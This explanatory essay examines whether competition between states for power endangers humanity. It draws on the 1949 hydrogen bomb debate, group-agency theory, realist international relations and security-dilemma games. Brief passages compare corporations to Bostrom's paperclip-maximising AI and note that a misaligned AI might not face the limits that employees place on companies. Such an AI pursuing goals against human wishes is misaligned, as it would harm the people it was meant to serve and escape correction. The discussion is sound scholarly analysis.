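# Do states compete for power in ways that threaten long-term human welfare?

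## The claim and the ideas it rests on

States compete for power, which they draw from arms, wealth, population and technology. Many writers have argued that this competition can lead states to act in ways that don't serve their own people, and that since the invention of nuclear weapons this has become a danger to humanity as a whole. The argument began in political philosophy and the study of international relations. Today it appears mostly in work on catastrophic risk, where writers apply it to biotechnology and artificial intelligence as well as to nuclear weapons.

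The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb illustrates the worry. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than many American physicists had expected. Within weeks officials in Washington were debating a "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to ignite heavy hydrogen and might release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that all its members hoped to avoid developing such weapons. Six of the eight who signed wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other nations to pledge not to build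 it.

David Lilienthal's memorandum to President Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), records that the five commissioners then split. Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, and two colleagues opposed the weapon. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and build the bomb if the talks failed. Dean feared that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a monopoly, yet his proposed message to the Kremlin began by saying that the United States did not wish to develop it. The heads of the armed forces were less reluctant. According to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they argued that the Soviets would not hesitate to pursue the weapon and that the United States should get it first.

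In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced on 31 January that work on the bomb would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved". Nobody achieved such a plan. The Nuclear Museum's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) reports that the United States set off its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, with a force of ten megatons, and that the Soviet Union followed less than a year later.

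### The terms

A state is the lasting organisation that rules a territory and claims the sole right to use force there. This definition goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. A government is the people and offices that run a state at a given time. For example, the American state kept the hydrogen bomb when Truman's government left office in January 1953.

Power is the capacity to get one's way against others, through arms, wealth, people or technology. A state can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Guive Assadi's paper on how competition shapes the long run, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of North Korea. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

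Scholars of international relations say that states exist in anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with a good deal of order. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it believes is seeking a bomb, but it cannot force that country to stop.

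A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The hydrogen bomb looks like one only if we assume that the Soviet Union, too, preferred a world in which neither side had it. In 1949 the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had barely begun to build them. A world without hydrogen bombs would have preserved the American lead, so Stalin may have preferred a world in which both sides had them. If he did, the two governments disagreed about which outcome was better, and there was no bargain that both wanted.

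Assadi quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be among the worst events in history, but it might not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild.

### Where the idea comes from

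Much of the reasoning behind the claim comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no common ruler have reason to fear one another and strike first, and so have reason to accept a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. He saw that sovereigns then face each other in the same condition their subjects have escaped, armed and watchful. This did not trouble him greatly, because he thought rulers who stood ready for war also protected their subjects' work and livelihood.

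Nuclear weapons weakened that consolation. In April 1945, before any atomic bomb had exploded, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Truman in a memo that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" if the weapon spread unchecked. He wrote that the American monopoly could not last, but that national and international regulation might still save the peace. Alex Wellerstein reproduces the memo among the documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*. *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, published by Teaching Social Studies, recounts that Einstein came out of the war convinced that humanity faced annihilation and spent much of his last decade arguing for a world government. In the 1980s the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler applied the idea to all of history in a parable about an aggressive tribe whose neighbours must flee, submit or become like it.

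Current writers on existential risk have inherited both the fear of sudden destruction and the idea of a slow drift. Assadi, who is concerned mainly with the drift, coined the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition sends in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and he points out that such a future need not involve extinction. The charity adviser Founders Pledge is concerned with catastrophe. Its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* treats competition between the strongest states as a root driver of several risks, because it leads governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies. Founders Pledge adds that the size of these effects is very uncertain, and that for some of them it is unclear whether competition raises or lowers the risk.

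### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. States and large companies act enough like single agents, or competition filters them enough, for their conduct to have a direction. Either would do. If neither holds, what people call a state's conduct is a heap of unrelated decisions and nobody can say where it tends.
2. The direction is towards more power. This is a claim about the general run of conduct over decades, and it allows for many exceptions.
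3. What adds to power often differs from what serves people. Assadi's example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, but a given piece of land could feed more of them, so they tended to win the fights over territory.
4. With modern technology the difference can cause extinction or permanent loss. The loss could come in a war or an accident. It could also come slowly, as in gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces the human beings that these depend on.
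5. So those best placed to control dangerous technologies also have reasons to race for them. A race is a contest to obtain a technology first, in which care about safety costs speed.

The step to the fifth premise holds only where the dangerous technology also brings power, or where the people in charge believe that it does. In 1949, people disagreed about whether the hydrogen bomb would bring power. The five commissioners agreed that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area that the United States could destroy in retaliation, compared with building more atomic bombs. They also agreed that delivery by ship might leave the country more exposed than its rival. Lilienthal wanted the United States to stay strong and opposed the bomb partly because he thought it would make the country weaker. The physicist Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that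 the advisers who opposed the weapon had been basically correct. A government can therefore join a race by misjudging its own interest, and better analysis might sometimes keep it out.

The fourth premise needs similar care. The same memorandum mentions the possibility that perhaps ten hydrogen bombs would pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. States later exploded far more than ten in the open air. The fallout harmed people near the test sites and others farther away, but it did not endanger the species. The commissioners had presented their figure as tentative, and its failure does not show that a large nuclear war would be safe. But it does show that anyone who claims a weapon could cause extinction needs to explain how.

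### Three readings of "competing for power"

People who say that states compete for power may mean different processes. One is what scholars call the security dilemma, in which leaders arm because they fear what others will do, and so frighten others. Another is selection for power, in which practices that help a society win contests spread whether or not anyone wants them. The competition may also persist because particular people inside states and companies gain money, budgets, rank or influence from it. All three could be true of the same event, but each can also hold without the others, and they can be distinguished in the case of the hydrogen bomb.

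Fermi is an example of the search for safety. He disliked the weapon and tried to prevent its development. Even so, Peter Galison and Barton Bernstein found in *In Any Light* (1989) that he reluctantly concluded America had to develop it if the Soviets did. Recent events gave grounds for such fears. Mao Zedong had proclaimed the People's Republic of China in October, and days before the decision Truman learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for Moscow while working on the wartime bomb project, according to Oxford University Press's blog.

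Edward Teller's support for the hydrogen bomb is harder to explain by fear of the Soviet Union. He was already working almost exclusively on the weapon in the last year of the Second World War, when the Soviets were allies and most of his colleagues were trying to finish the atomic bomb. Galison and Bernstein describe him as its most consistent supporter of all the participants, on scientific as well as strategic grounds, and he later lobbied successfully for a new weapons laboratory. It would be unfair to attribute this to self-interest alone, since he plainly believed in the danger too. Ken Young and Warner Schilling, in *Super Bomb* (2019), trace the whole conflict to the distinct institutional interests of the commission, the Los Alamos laboratory, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. Lilienthal warned Truman in a memorandum that several scientists had become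 "missionaries for the project" and that a congressional committee was about to act. Truman complained that the military establishment was blitzing him into it, though History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* adds that he seems to have had little real doubt about the outcome.

Selection is the hardest to find in four months of meetings. No state vanished because it lacked a hydrogen bomb, and Assadi himself observes that when technology changes fast, competition has little time to weed out practices poorly suited to the new technology. Selection matters over a longer span. Even if every official in Washington and Moscow had been calm, disinterested and opposed to the weapon, some other government might have built it later. If the bomb had brought victories, that government's methods would have spread by conquest or imitation.

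The remedy depends on the cause. Where the cause is fear, reassurance can work if each side can check on the other. Fermi and Rabi relied on this, since they thought it highly probable that the United States could detect a Soviet test without inspectors, and they noted that it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviets cheated. A pledge of that kind might have satisfied Dean, but it would have done nothing about the desire for new work within a laboratory. Young and Schilling find that the same quarrel continued over tactical nuclear weapons and air defence after Truman had decided.

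A promise between two rivals is too narrow to stop selection, because the next rival has not made it. The rule has to bind everyone who could gain by breaking it. American officials drew up a plan close to this in 1946. It would have given an international authority a monopoly on uranium and control of all the dangerous stages of atomic work. According to PBS, Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added provisions for swift punishment over the protests of Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, and the Soviet Union objected.

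If insiders are the problem, the solution lies in domestic changes to who gives advice, who gets the contracts and how much the public knows. The General Advisory Committee asked the government to declassify enough information to state its policy openly, and most of the commissioners also wanted the president to speak publicly. But openness might not solve the problem. Lilienthal's memorandum also warned of leaks and inflammatory speeches, and Brien McMahon, the senator who pressed hardest for a crash programme, answered to voters.

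### What can be said for states

The argument leaves out much that states do well. A state, defined as the organisation that holds the sole right to use force in a territory, has taken that right away from feuding families, private armies and bandits. Hobbes thought this worth almost any sacrifice. States also run courts in which a weak party can sometimes beat a strong one, and they pay for clean water, vaccination and the control of epidemics. These are collective action problems too, and states routinely solve them. Anyone who wants less powerful states has to explain who would do this work and what would stop private violence from coming back.

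States also cooperate under anarchy, and sometimes they give up an advantage. Assadi cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. He also notes that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would probably make their economies more competitive. A state that sought only power would not choose this policy. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both contributed to the eradication of smallpox and signed treaties limiting their nuclear arsenals.

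This bears on the second and third premises, about how steadily states pursue power and how often the pursuit hurts people, but not on the claim that modern weapons could cause an irreversible disaster. The defender has a real case on those two premises, and some of the evidence comes from the history of the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 the United States exploded a device with a yield of 15 megatons, more than two and a half times what its scientists had expected. The Livermore laboratory, which Teller had lobbied for, then proposed a bigger one. President Eisenhower vetoed it because it was too powerful, and the United States has never tested a device larger than the 1954 one.

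## Whether a state or a company can have aims of its own

We can describe Eisenhower's veto of the Livermore bomb as a president overruling a laboratory or as the United States holding back. People who say that states compete for power treat a state as something that wants and decides, which may be only a figure of speech. If it is, the premise that the conduct of states has a direction has to rest on something other than what states want.

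### The case for treating states as agents

Hobbes, who gave an early version of the case, described the state as an "artificial man" in the introduction to *Leviathan*. In his account, the state can act as a single person because its subjects authorise a sovereign to speak and decide for them. If the sovereign is a monarch, the state's will is simply the monarch's. But Hobbes also allowed the sovereign to be an assembly, and modern states spread their decisions over many assemblies, ministries and courts, which makes it much less clear whose will the state has.

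In *The state as person in international theory*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2004) argues that states really do have beliefs and interests. His colleagues constantly attribute these to states, but when pressed, most say that states only behave as if they were persons. States know how to fight wars, although no individual can wage one and nobody in a modern army knows how to do all the jobs it requires. A group can also pursue something that none of its members wants, because they go along with it out of solidarity, to avoid a quarrel, or because a rule binds them. And a state can keep its identity after all its members have died or left.

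Wendt claimed only that states have purposes, as do other organisations with a central authority that can bind their members. He left out the European Union and most international bodies because they lack such an authority. His basic case assumes that a state's intentions depend entirely on the people in it, and he thought that states could not be conscious if everything is ultimately physical.

The philosopher Christian List (2021) sets a similar standard in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent must represent how things are, have goals, and be able to act on both. For example, List goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. A state plausibly meets these conditions. Its intelligence services track what is happening in the world, its budgets and strategy papers set out its goals, and its soldiers and diplomats act on them. List argues that if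 we can't explain an organisation's behaviour without attributing aims to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has them. Economists treat firms as having aims, and students of the Cold War often model the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game.

This argument is only as strong as the explanations it relies on. A model in which the United States feared a Soviet monopoly correctly predicts that it would build the hydrogen bomb. An account in which the armed forces and a congressional committee had more influence on Truman than three commissioners did makes the same prediction. The single-player model is simpler, which counts in its favor, but its success doesn't show that the country had an aim. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any state is in practice the perfect corporate agent he described.

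### Three officials and a weapon

List and Philip Pettit made a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011), which starts from how groups combine their members' judgements. The critical notice *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012) connects the book with a 2002 paper in which List and Pettit generalised a puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose that three officials must decide on a new weapon. They agree that the country should build it if the threat is real and the weapon would work, and otherwise not. They hold these views:

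| | The threat is real | The weapon would work | Build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official's views are consistent, but the committee votes two to one that the threat is real, that the weapon would work, and that the country should not build it.

The committee can't leave its findings inconsistent, because the treasury needs to know whether to release the money, and next year's committee will want to know whether this one found a threat. So the officials need a rule for turning their votes into a consistent position, and the choice of rule can decide the policy. If they vote on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, the country builds the weapon. If they vote on the conclusion alone, it does not, but then they must give up one of their findings, and the vote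 doesn't settle which. They could choose the consistent position that overturns the fewest individual votes, but three positions tie here, each overturning four of the nine votes, so they would also need a tie-break. Or they could require more than a two-thirds majority for every finding, which with three members means unanimity, but they aren't unanimous on any of the three questions.

*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) sets out a general result that List and Pettit proved. No procedure can at once accept every consistent combination of members' views, always return a complete and consistent position, give all members equal weight, and settle each question by the votes on that question alone, using the same rule for every question. A president who decides alone, roughly as Truman did on the hydrogen bomb, gives up equal weight. List and Pettit would rather keep the votes equal and let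 the answers to some questions override the votes on others.

A committee that follows their advice can adopt a policy that all its members oppose. Suppose the three officials add a third condition, that the country can afford the weapon, and each doubts a different condition. All three now oppose the weapon, but each condition still passes by two votes to one, so they will order it if they vote on the conditions.

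An observer who knew every official's opinion but not the procedure could therefore still get the policy wrong. This is a reason to treat the committee as a unit. It also complicates Wendt's view that two states whose members had the same intentions would have the same intentions as states. That view holds only if the members' intentions include their acceptance of a procedure.

But the dilemma does not show that the committee has aims. A rule for combining votes can produce a consistent position on one occasion, but an aim has to guide conduct over time, through setbacks and changes of circumstance. The procedure does not favour building weapons either. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses a court that must grant a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the complaint about the evidence, another only the one about the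 confession, and the third rejects both. Two of the three favour a retrial, but each complaint fails by two votes to one, so voting on each complaint separately would deny it. If our officials thought that either a real threat or a working weapon was reason enough to build, then with the same pattern of votes this procedure would block a weapon that most of them wanted.

Moen's own objection is that officials can anticipate how the voting procedure will affect the result. Official B believes in the threat but opposes the weapon. If B knows that the committee will vote on the reasons, B can vote that the threat is not real, and C can likewise vote that the weapon would not work. The committee then rejects the weapon, as it would have in a straight vote on the conclusion. If B and C care most about getting their findings accepted, they can support the weapon in a straight vote, which gives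 the same result as a vote on the reasons. Either way, Moen argues, what the members care about explains the policy, and the procedure does not. When B and C misstate their views to defeat the weapon, the committee puts on record that there is no threat and that the weapon would fail, although most of its members believe the opposite on both points.

Moen assumes that voters know how the others will vote. This is plausible in a committee of three but less so in a state, where an intelligence service assesses the threat, a laboratory tests the weapon and a legislature approves the money, perhaps years apart. An official who would like to skew the threat assessment may have no say in it. In small bodies, though, the members probably explain the decisions better than the procedure does. *Accounting for groups*, a study of a powerful international regulatory board, found that the board broke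 each of List and Pettit's conditions in ways that the conduct of individuals straightforwardly explains.

### Bargaining agencies and changing governments

*Essence of Decision* (1971), by the political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known attack on the idea that a state acts as a single decision-maker. Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways: as a contest between two rational governments, as the output of organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. Some of the facts are hard to understand without looking inside the state. The Soviet Union tried to put missiles in Cuba secretly, yet its troops left the launch sites without camouflage and laid them out as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. Soldiers following a manual are more likely to have done this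 than a single planner trying to keep the missiles secret.

In Allison's account of bargaining, known as bureaucratic politics, a state can adopt a policy that no participant chose, because each agency pursues its own ends and the result is a compromise or an accident of who was in the room. Young and Schilling's account of the hydrogen bomb decision partly fits this, but the five commissioners sat in the same institution and still split, so their posts cannot explain their votes. If most of the agencies involved want larger budgets, their compromises will tend towards larger budgets, so bargaining can also move policy in a consistent direction that nobody planned. Allison studied a thirteen-day crisis, while the premise is about conduct over decades, in which many accidents could cancel out.

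Others object that aims belong to governments, which change while states last. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled around 1990. It was the same state, with the same territory and many of the same officials, but its supposed aim had reversed. A defender of state agency can reply that people change their minds too. Sceptics have more trouble explaining policies that outlast the people who made them. Every American president since Truman, for example, has kept thermonuclear weapons. Trained staff, long contracts and standing forces pass from one government to the next, so ending a policy takes more effort than continuing it.

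### How strong a claim the argument needs

We might claim that a state literally has aims, in the sense Wendt and List have in mind. A weaker claim is that a state behaves as if it had aims, so we can predict much of what it does by pretending that it has them. A still weaker claim is that a state has no aims but its conduct has a direction anyway, just as rising rents can drive poorer families out of a city without anybody aiming at that.

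Much of the argument requires only that states tend towards more power, whether or not they aim for it. Power and welfare can diverge without anyone intending it. Assadi's early farmers displaced foragers, and his point holds whether or not a farming village had aims. The danger of catastrophe doesn't depend on states having aims either, because a nuclear war that began by accident, or through a bad compromise between government agencies, would kill as many people as one that a state had chosen.

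Whether states must have aims in order to move towards more power depends on the mechanism. If the methods of winning societies spread by selection, states can move towards more power without having aims. If states seek power out of fear, somebody has to notice a rival's forces and respond to them, so the state must behave at least as if it had beliefs and goals. The same is true of races, since a government that joins one speeds up because of what it expects a rival to do.

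States need to be more like agents for a remedy such as a treaty to work than for their competition to be dangerous. A treaty is supposed to bind later governments as well as the one that signed it, so a state must be able to make a commitment and keep it. A state that renegotiated its policy every month could not do this. Many treaties have survived changes of government, which is some evidence that states can at least behave like agents. Whether states literally have aims of their own matters most for blame, and a person can think that competition between states is dangerous without blaming any state for it.

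Whether states' conduct even has a direction depends on how they have behaved over long periods, which arguments about group minds cannot settle.

### Companies as artificial persons

A company seems a better candidate for having an aim. The law treats it as a person that can own property, sign contracts, sue in its own name and outlive its founders. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does.

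Legal personhood alone is weak evidence that a state or company has aims of its own. Wendt distinguishes legal persons, who have rights and obligations, from psychological persons, who have certain mental capacities. Infants are legal persons before they can plan anything, and medieval courts put animals on trial. Legal status and actual capacities can also differ in states. Wendt gives the examples of Somalia, which other states recognised although no government controlled its territory, and Taiwan, which had such a government but lacked recognition.

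The pressure to earn a return is better evidence that companies have a goal. In *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Dominic Leggett names three sources of this pressure. Limited liability lets investors pool their money without risking more than they put in, so most of them care only about returns. The law, he claims, requires managers to put shareholder value first, and anyone in the company who pushes for something else risks losing their position. Finally, the companies with the highest returns, rather than their competitors, attract the capital to expand.

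Leggett's account of the law is too strict. British directors must promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, but under the Companies Act 2006 they must also have regard to employees, the community and the environment. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the United States Supreme Court noted that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. The other two pressures don't depend on a legal duty to put profit first, and they probably matter more, since a chief executive who is legally free to accept lower profits may still lose investors by doing so.

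### The comparison with a runaway machine

Leggett compares corporate capitalism to a superintelligent system imagined by Bostrom, which has the goal of making paperclips and uses up the whole planet to make them. AI researchers would call this system misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2017) likewise claims that the corporation is already devouring humanity and the earth, as futurists fear AI will. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman describes states as well as corporations as artificial agents, to which people handed over many decisions long before they built intelligent computers. List even suggests that group agency can count as a special case of artificial intelligence.

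The comparison is most useful for thinking about goals that are nearly right. The Quiet Babylon blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* suggests that pursuing profit was for a long time close to, but not the same as, improving people's lives. A company that can earn money only by selling good medicine will help people. If it later finds that it can earn more by lobbying for weaker rules, the same goal will lead it to do harm, even if nobody in the company has become wicked. The comparison also suggests that replacing a bad manager may change little, because the successor has to satisfy the same investors.

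Saying that a state or a company has aims is misleading when it suggests a single mind with a plan. *The singularity already happened*, a later blog post on the same theme, points out that most companies don't last as long as the average person lives, so they have little time to plot the destruction of humanity. Destroying humanity would also be bad for profits. This is a fair reply to anyone who fears a scheming company, but Leggett's machine is the whole market, and a succession of short-lived firms can ruin a forest or a fishery without any of them planning to. He writes of the machine's "single goal", but the pressures he lists would give the market a direction even if it had no goal.

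Companies also work through people. An engineer can refuse an order, leak a document or quit, and a company can't make decisions faster than its staff can talk to each other. A misaligned AI system might face neither limit. These limits are not very reliable in companies, since people often carry out orders they dislike. The limits would also weaken if companies replaced their staff with AI.

A state can fine a company, break it up or revoke its charter, but no authority has that power over a state. Leggett thinks that corporate money has bought some of the state's power over companies or turned it to other ends, and he may be right, but the power exists. The picture of a machine that nobody can switch off therefore fits states better than companies, even though companies come closer to having one narrow goal.

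## Why insecurity leads states to seek power

No authority above states can shut them down or reliably rescue them. Britain and France had promised to help Poland in 1939, but Germany and the Soviet Union still overran it in about five weeks. Leaders who remember such cases have a reason to want power even if they dislike war and have no wish to rule anyone else. Realists, the scholars who explain international politics mainly by insecurity and power, have made the most detailed case that insecurity pushes states to seek more power, but they disagree about when states would stop. A state that wants only enough power to be safe might eventually be satisfied, but one that can never feel safe will keep seeking more.

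### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers want as much power as they can get. By great powers he meant states that could put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the world. He went through his assumptions again in a published interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006):

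1. The system is anarchic.
2. All great powers have some ability to attack others.
3. States can never be certain of each other's intentions.
4. States seek to survive.
5. Great powers are rational and think strategically.

Mearsheimer claims that these five conditions, none of which is greed or hatred, together make even peaceful states behave aggressively. We can see how by dropping them one at a time. If there were a world police force, a threatened state could call it. If no state had weapons fit for attack, a hostile neighbour could do little harm. If governments could know each other's present and future intentions, the peaceful ones could recognise each other and relax. A state that did not mind being conquered would have nothing to fear, and irrational leaders might ignore the danger. When all five conditions hold, leaders fear each other and know they have to look after themselves.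 They also see that a state is less likely to be attacked if it is much stronger than its neighbours.

So far this is a reason to want more power than one's rivals, but not to want as much as possible. Mearsheimer adds that leaders can't tell how big a lead would be enough, particularly since they have to guess how strong their rivals will be in ten or twenty years. The safest position is hegemony, in which a state dominates its region so thoroughly that no neighbour could seriously challenge it. He thinks the oceans make it nearly impossible to dominate the whole world, so a great power will try to dominate its own region and keep others from dominating theirs. By his account, only the United States has dominated its region in modern times. He thinks great powers still weigh the likely losses from a war, and wait when those look too high.

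Like Mearsheimer, the earlier realist Hans Morgenthau held that states constantly look for chances to gain power, but he attributed this to a built-in will to power. Mearsheimer rejected that explanation. If he is right that the cause is insecurity, a state made safe by other means would want less power.

### Waltz and the idea of enough power

Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) revived realism, also traced the competition to anarchy. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) credited Morgenthau with seeing that people who compete for scarce goods with nobody to arbitrate will struggle for power, even if they want nothing evil. But Waltz thought states should pursue only an "appropriate" amount of power, because a state that grows too strong frightens the others into joining forces against it and may end up less safe than before.

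Scholars call Waltz a defensive realist and Mearsheimer an offensive realist. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, explains that defensive realists expect states to stop well short of hegemony where geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender. Mearsheimer thinks even powerful states seldom believe they have enough power.

Mearsheimer traces his disagreement with Waltz to their different assumptions. He says Waltz assumes only that states exist in anarchy and want to survive, and explicitly declines to assume that they are rational. However, a dissertation on the academic website E-IR finds passages in Waltz that also match Mearsheimer's assumptions about weapons and uncertain intentions. If so, the two men disagree mostly about whether a frightened state gains anything by expanding, and history can help answer that.

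Mearsheimer's strongest examples are Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, each of which tried to dominate its region. Waltz could reply that these states acted foolishly, and that explaining foolish policies requires a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer calls this an "escape hatch". The complaint is fair, because a theory that excludes so many of the most aggressive great powers leaves out much of what we want explained.

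But these cases also count against Mearsheimer. All three attempts ended in defeat, and by the end of 1945 foreign armies occupied Germany and Japan. He assumes that great powers are rational, and he accepts in the interview that any strategically foolish act contradicts his theory. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* he answers that aggression often works, and cites a count in which the side that started the war won 39 of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980. Most of those wars were far smaller than an attempt to dominate Europe or East Asia, so the count is weak evidence that such an attempt is worth the risk.

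### The security dilemma as a game

In the security dilemma, two states can end up arming against each other even if both want only safety. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis used simple games to show when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to arm or hold back, and neither can see the other's choice. In each cell of this table, the first number is the outcome's value to our state and the second is its value to the rival.

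| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Our state holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Our state arms | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, including taking advantage of the other. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but who are each tempted to chase a passing hare.

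Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. If our state holds back, it gets 4 if the rival does too and nothing if the rival arms, so holding back is worth 4p on average. If our state arms, it gets 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival arms, so arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must be above 2/3. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back should therefore arm, even though it thinks the rival is probably peaceful. If the rival's leaders reason in the same way, both states will arm and get 2 each, although each could have had 4 if both had held back.

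Arming alone might be worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because an armed state could seize a valuable province. If the rival holds back, the state then gets 5 by arming and 4 by holding back. If the rival arms, the state gets 2 by arming and 0 by holding back. Arming is better in both cases, so more trust would make no difference. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a collective action problem in which both sides arm and get 2.

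A government may not know which of these games its rival is playing. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but the same threats can backfire against an insecure state by giving it more reason to arm. In the game, a greedy state values arming alone at 5 and will arm whatever it expects others to do. So an insecure government should also arm if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is greedy, even if it would trust another insecure state.

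The Stag Hunt also exposes a gap in Mearsheimer's argument. A state can never be certain of another's intentions, as he says, but it can hold back without certainty if it is confident enough. The confidence it needs depends on how much harm misplaced trust would do. If misplaced trust led to conquest, and we gave that outcome a value of −100 instead of 0, p would have to be above 99 per cent. Hardly any government could be so sure of a rival. Offensive realism is therefore most convincing where one mistake could be fatal, and much less convincing where a state that trusted too much would have time to recover.

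### Offence, defence and what weapons reveal

How much a state loses by misplaced trust depends partly on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Suppose that, with mountains and good fortifications, a state that held back alone would lose some ground but survive, which raises the value of that outcome from 0 to 1.5. The state should then hold back whenever p is above 1/3, which takes half as much confidence as before. Easy conquest makes trust more dangerous and increases the gain from arming alone. If that gain grows large enough, the Stag Hunt turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

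Jervis also looked at whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a state has a third choice besides arming and holding back, which is to build forts that protect it and threaten nobody. A government that plans to invade will not be content with forts, so one that buys only forts gives its neighbours some reason to trust it.

Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds. The most dangerous is one in which attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, the dilemma remains, though states can often be secure at the same time. If attack has the advantage and the weapons look different, peaceful states can identify each other and will get some warning of an aggressor, although aggression may still succeed. The safest world is one in which defence has the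 advantage and the weapons look different.

Weapons are often hard to classify as offensive or defensive. In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which sound purely defensive, to protect its troops while they attacked across the Suez Canal. Leaders can also misjudge whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Many European generals in 1914 expected to win quickly by attacking, but their armies then spent years in trench warfare, with neither side able to break through for long. The generals acted on what they believed about war, so a mistaken belief that conquest is easy can be about as dangerous as a correct one.

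Sebastian Rosato thinks Jervis claims too much for his approach. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He tests this against the record from 1871 to 1990. But he accepts that they compete more intensely at some times than at others. The balance of offence and defence might still explain part of that variation, and the intensity of competition matters a great deal to anyone worried about catastrophe.

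### How far cooperation can go

The games above are played once, while real states deal with each other year after year. Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each state holds back as long as the other does, and arms for good once the other has armed. A state that arms first gains 1 in the first year, by getting 5 instead of 4, and loses 2 in every later year, by getting 2 instead of 4. It does better to hold back if it values each year more than a third as much as the year before, as most governments probably do.

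The threat of retaliation restrains states only if the victim would survive to carry it out. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models repeated dealings between states that can conquer each other. In each period, the states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and their arms also affect how they settle other disputes. They can keep their forces small because each knows the other will respond if it builds more, but they can't go below a certain level. If both had almost no arms, one could build up suddenly and conquer the other before it caught up, leaving it unable to retaliate.

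An example with invented numbers shows why states can safely disarm only so far. Suppose that conquering its neighbour is worth 100 to a state. The attacker can suddenly add 30 divisions, and it loses 70 in total from the build-up, the war and the end of peaceful dealings. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the divisions on both sides. If each state normally keeps 10 divisions, the attacker will have 40 out of 50. Its 80 per cent chance of winning makes the attack worth 80 on average, which is more than the 70 it loses. If each state keeps 30, the attacker will have 60 out of 90, and the attack is worth only about 67. The two states could safely cut their forces to 23 divisions each, but no further. If a build-up could add 60 divisions with the same total losses, each state would have to keep at least 45.

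Fearon's result partly supports both kinds of realist. Even patient states that cooperate well can't disarm completely, but they don't have to build as many arms as they can. How heavily states arm under anarchy also depends on what they want. In a correction to the article, Fearon states that if one state comes to value territory more, its rival tends to arm more, at least where arms also help in other disputes and both sides choose their arms at the same time.

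### Friends under anarchy

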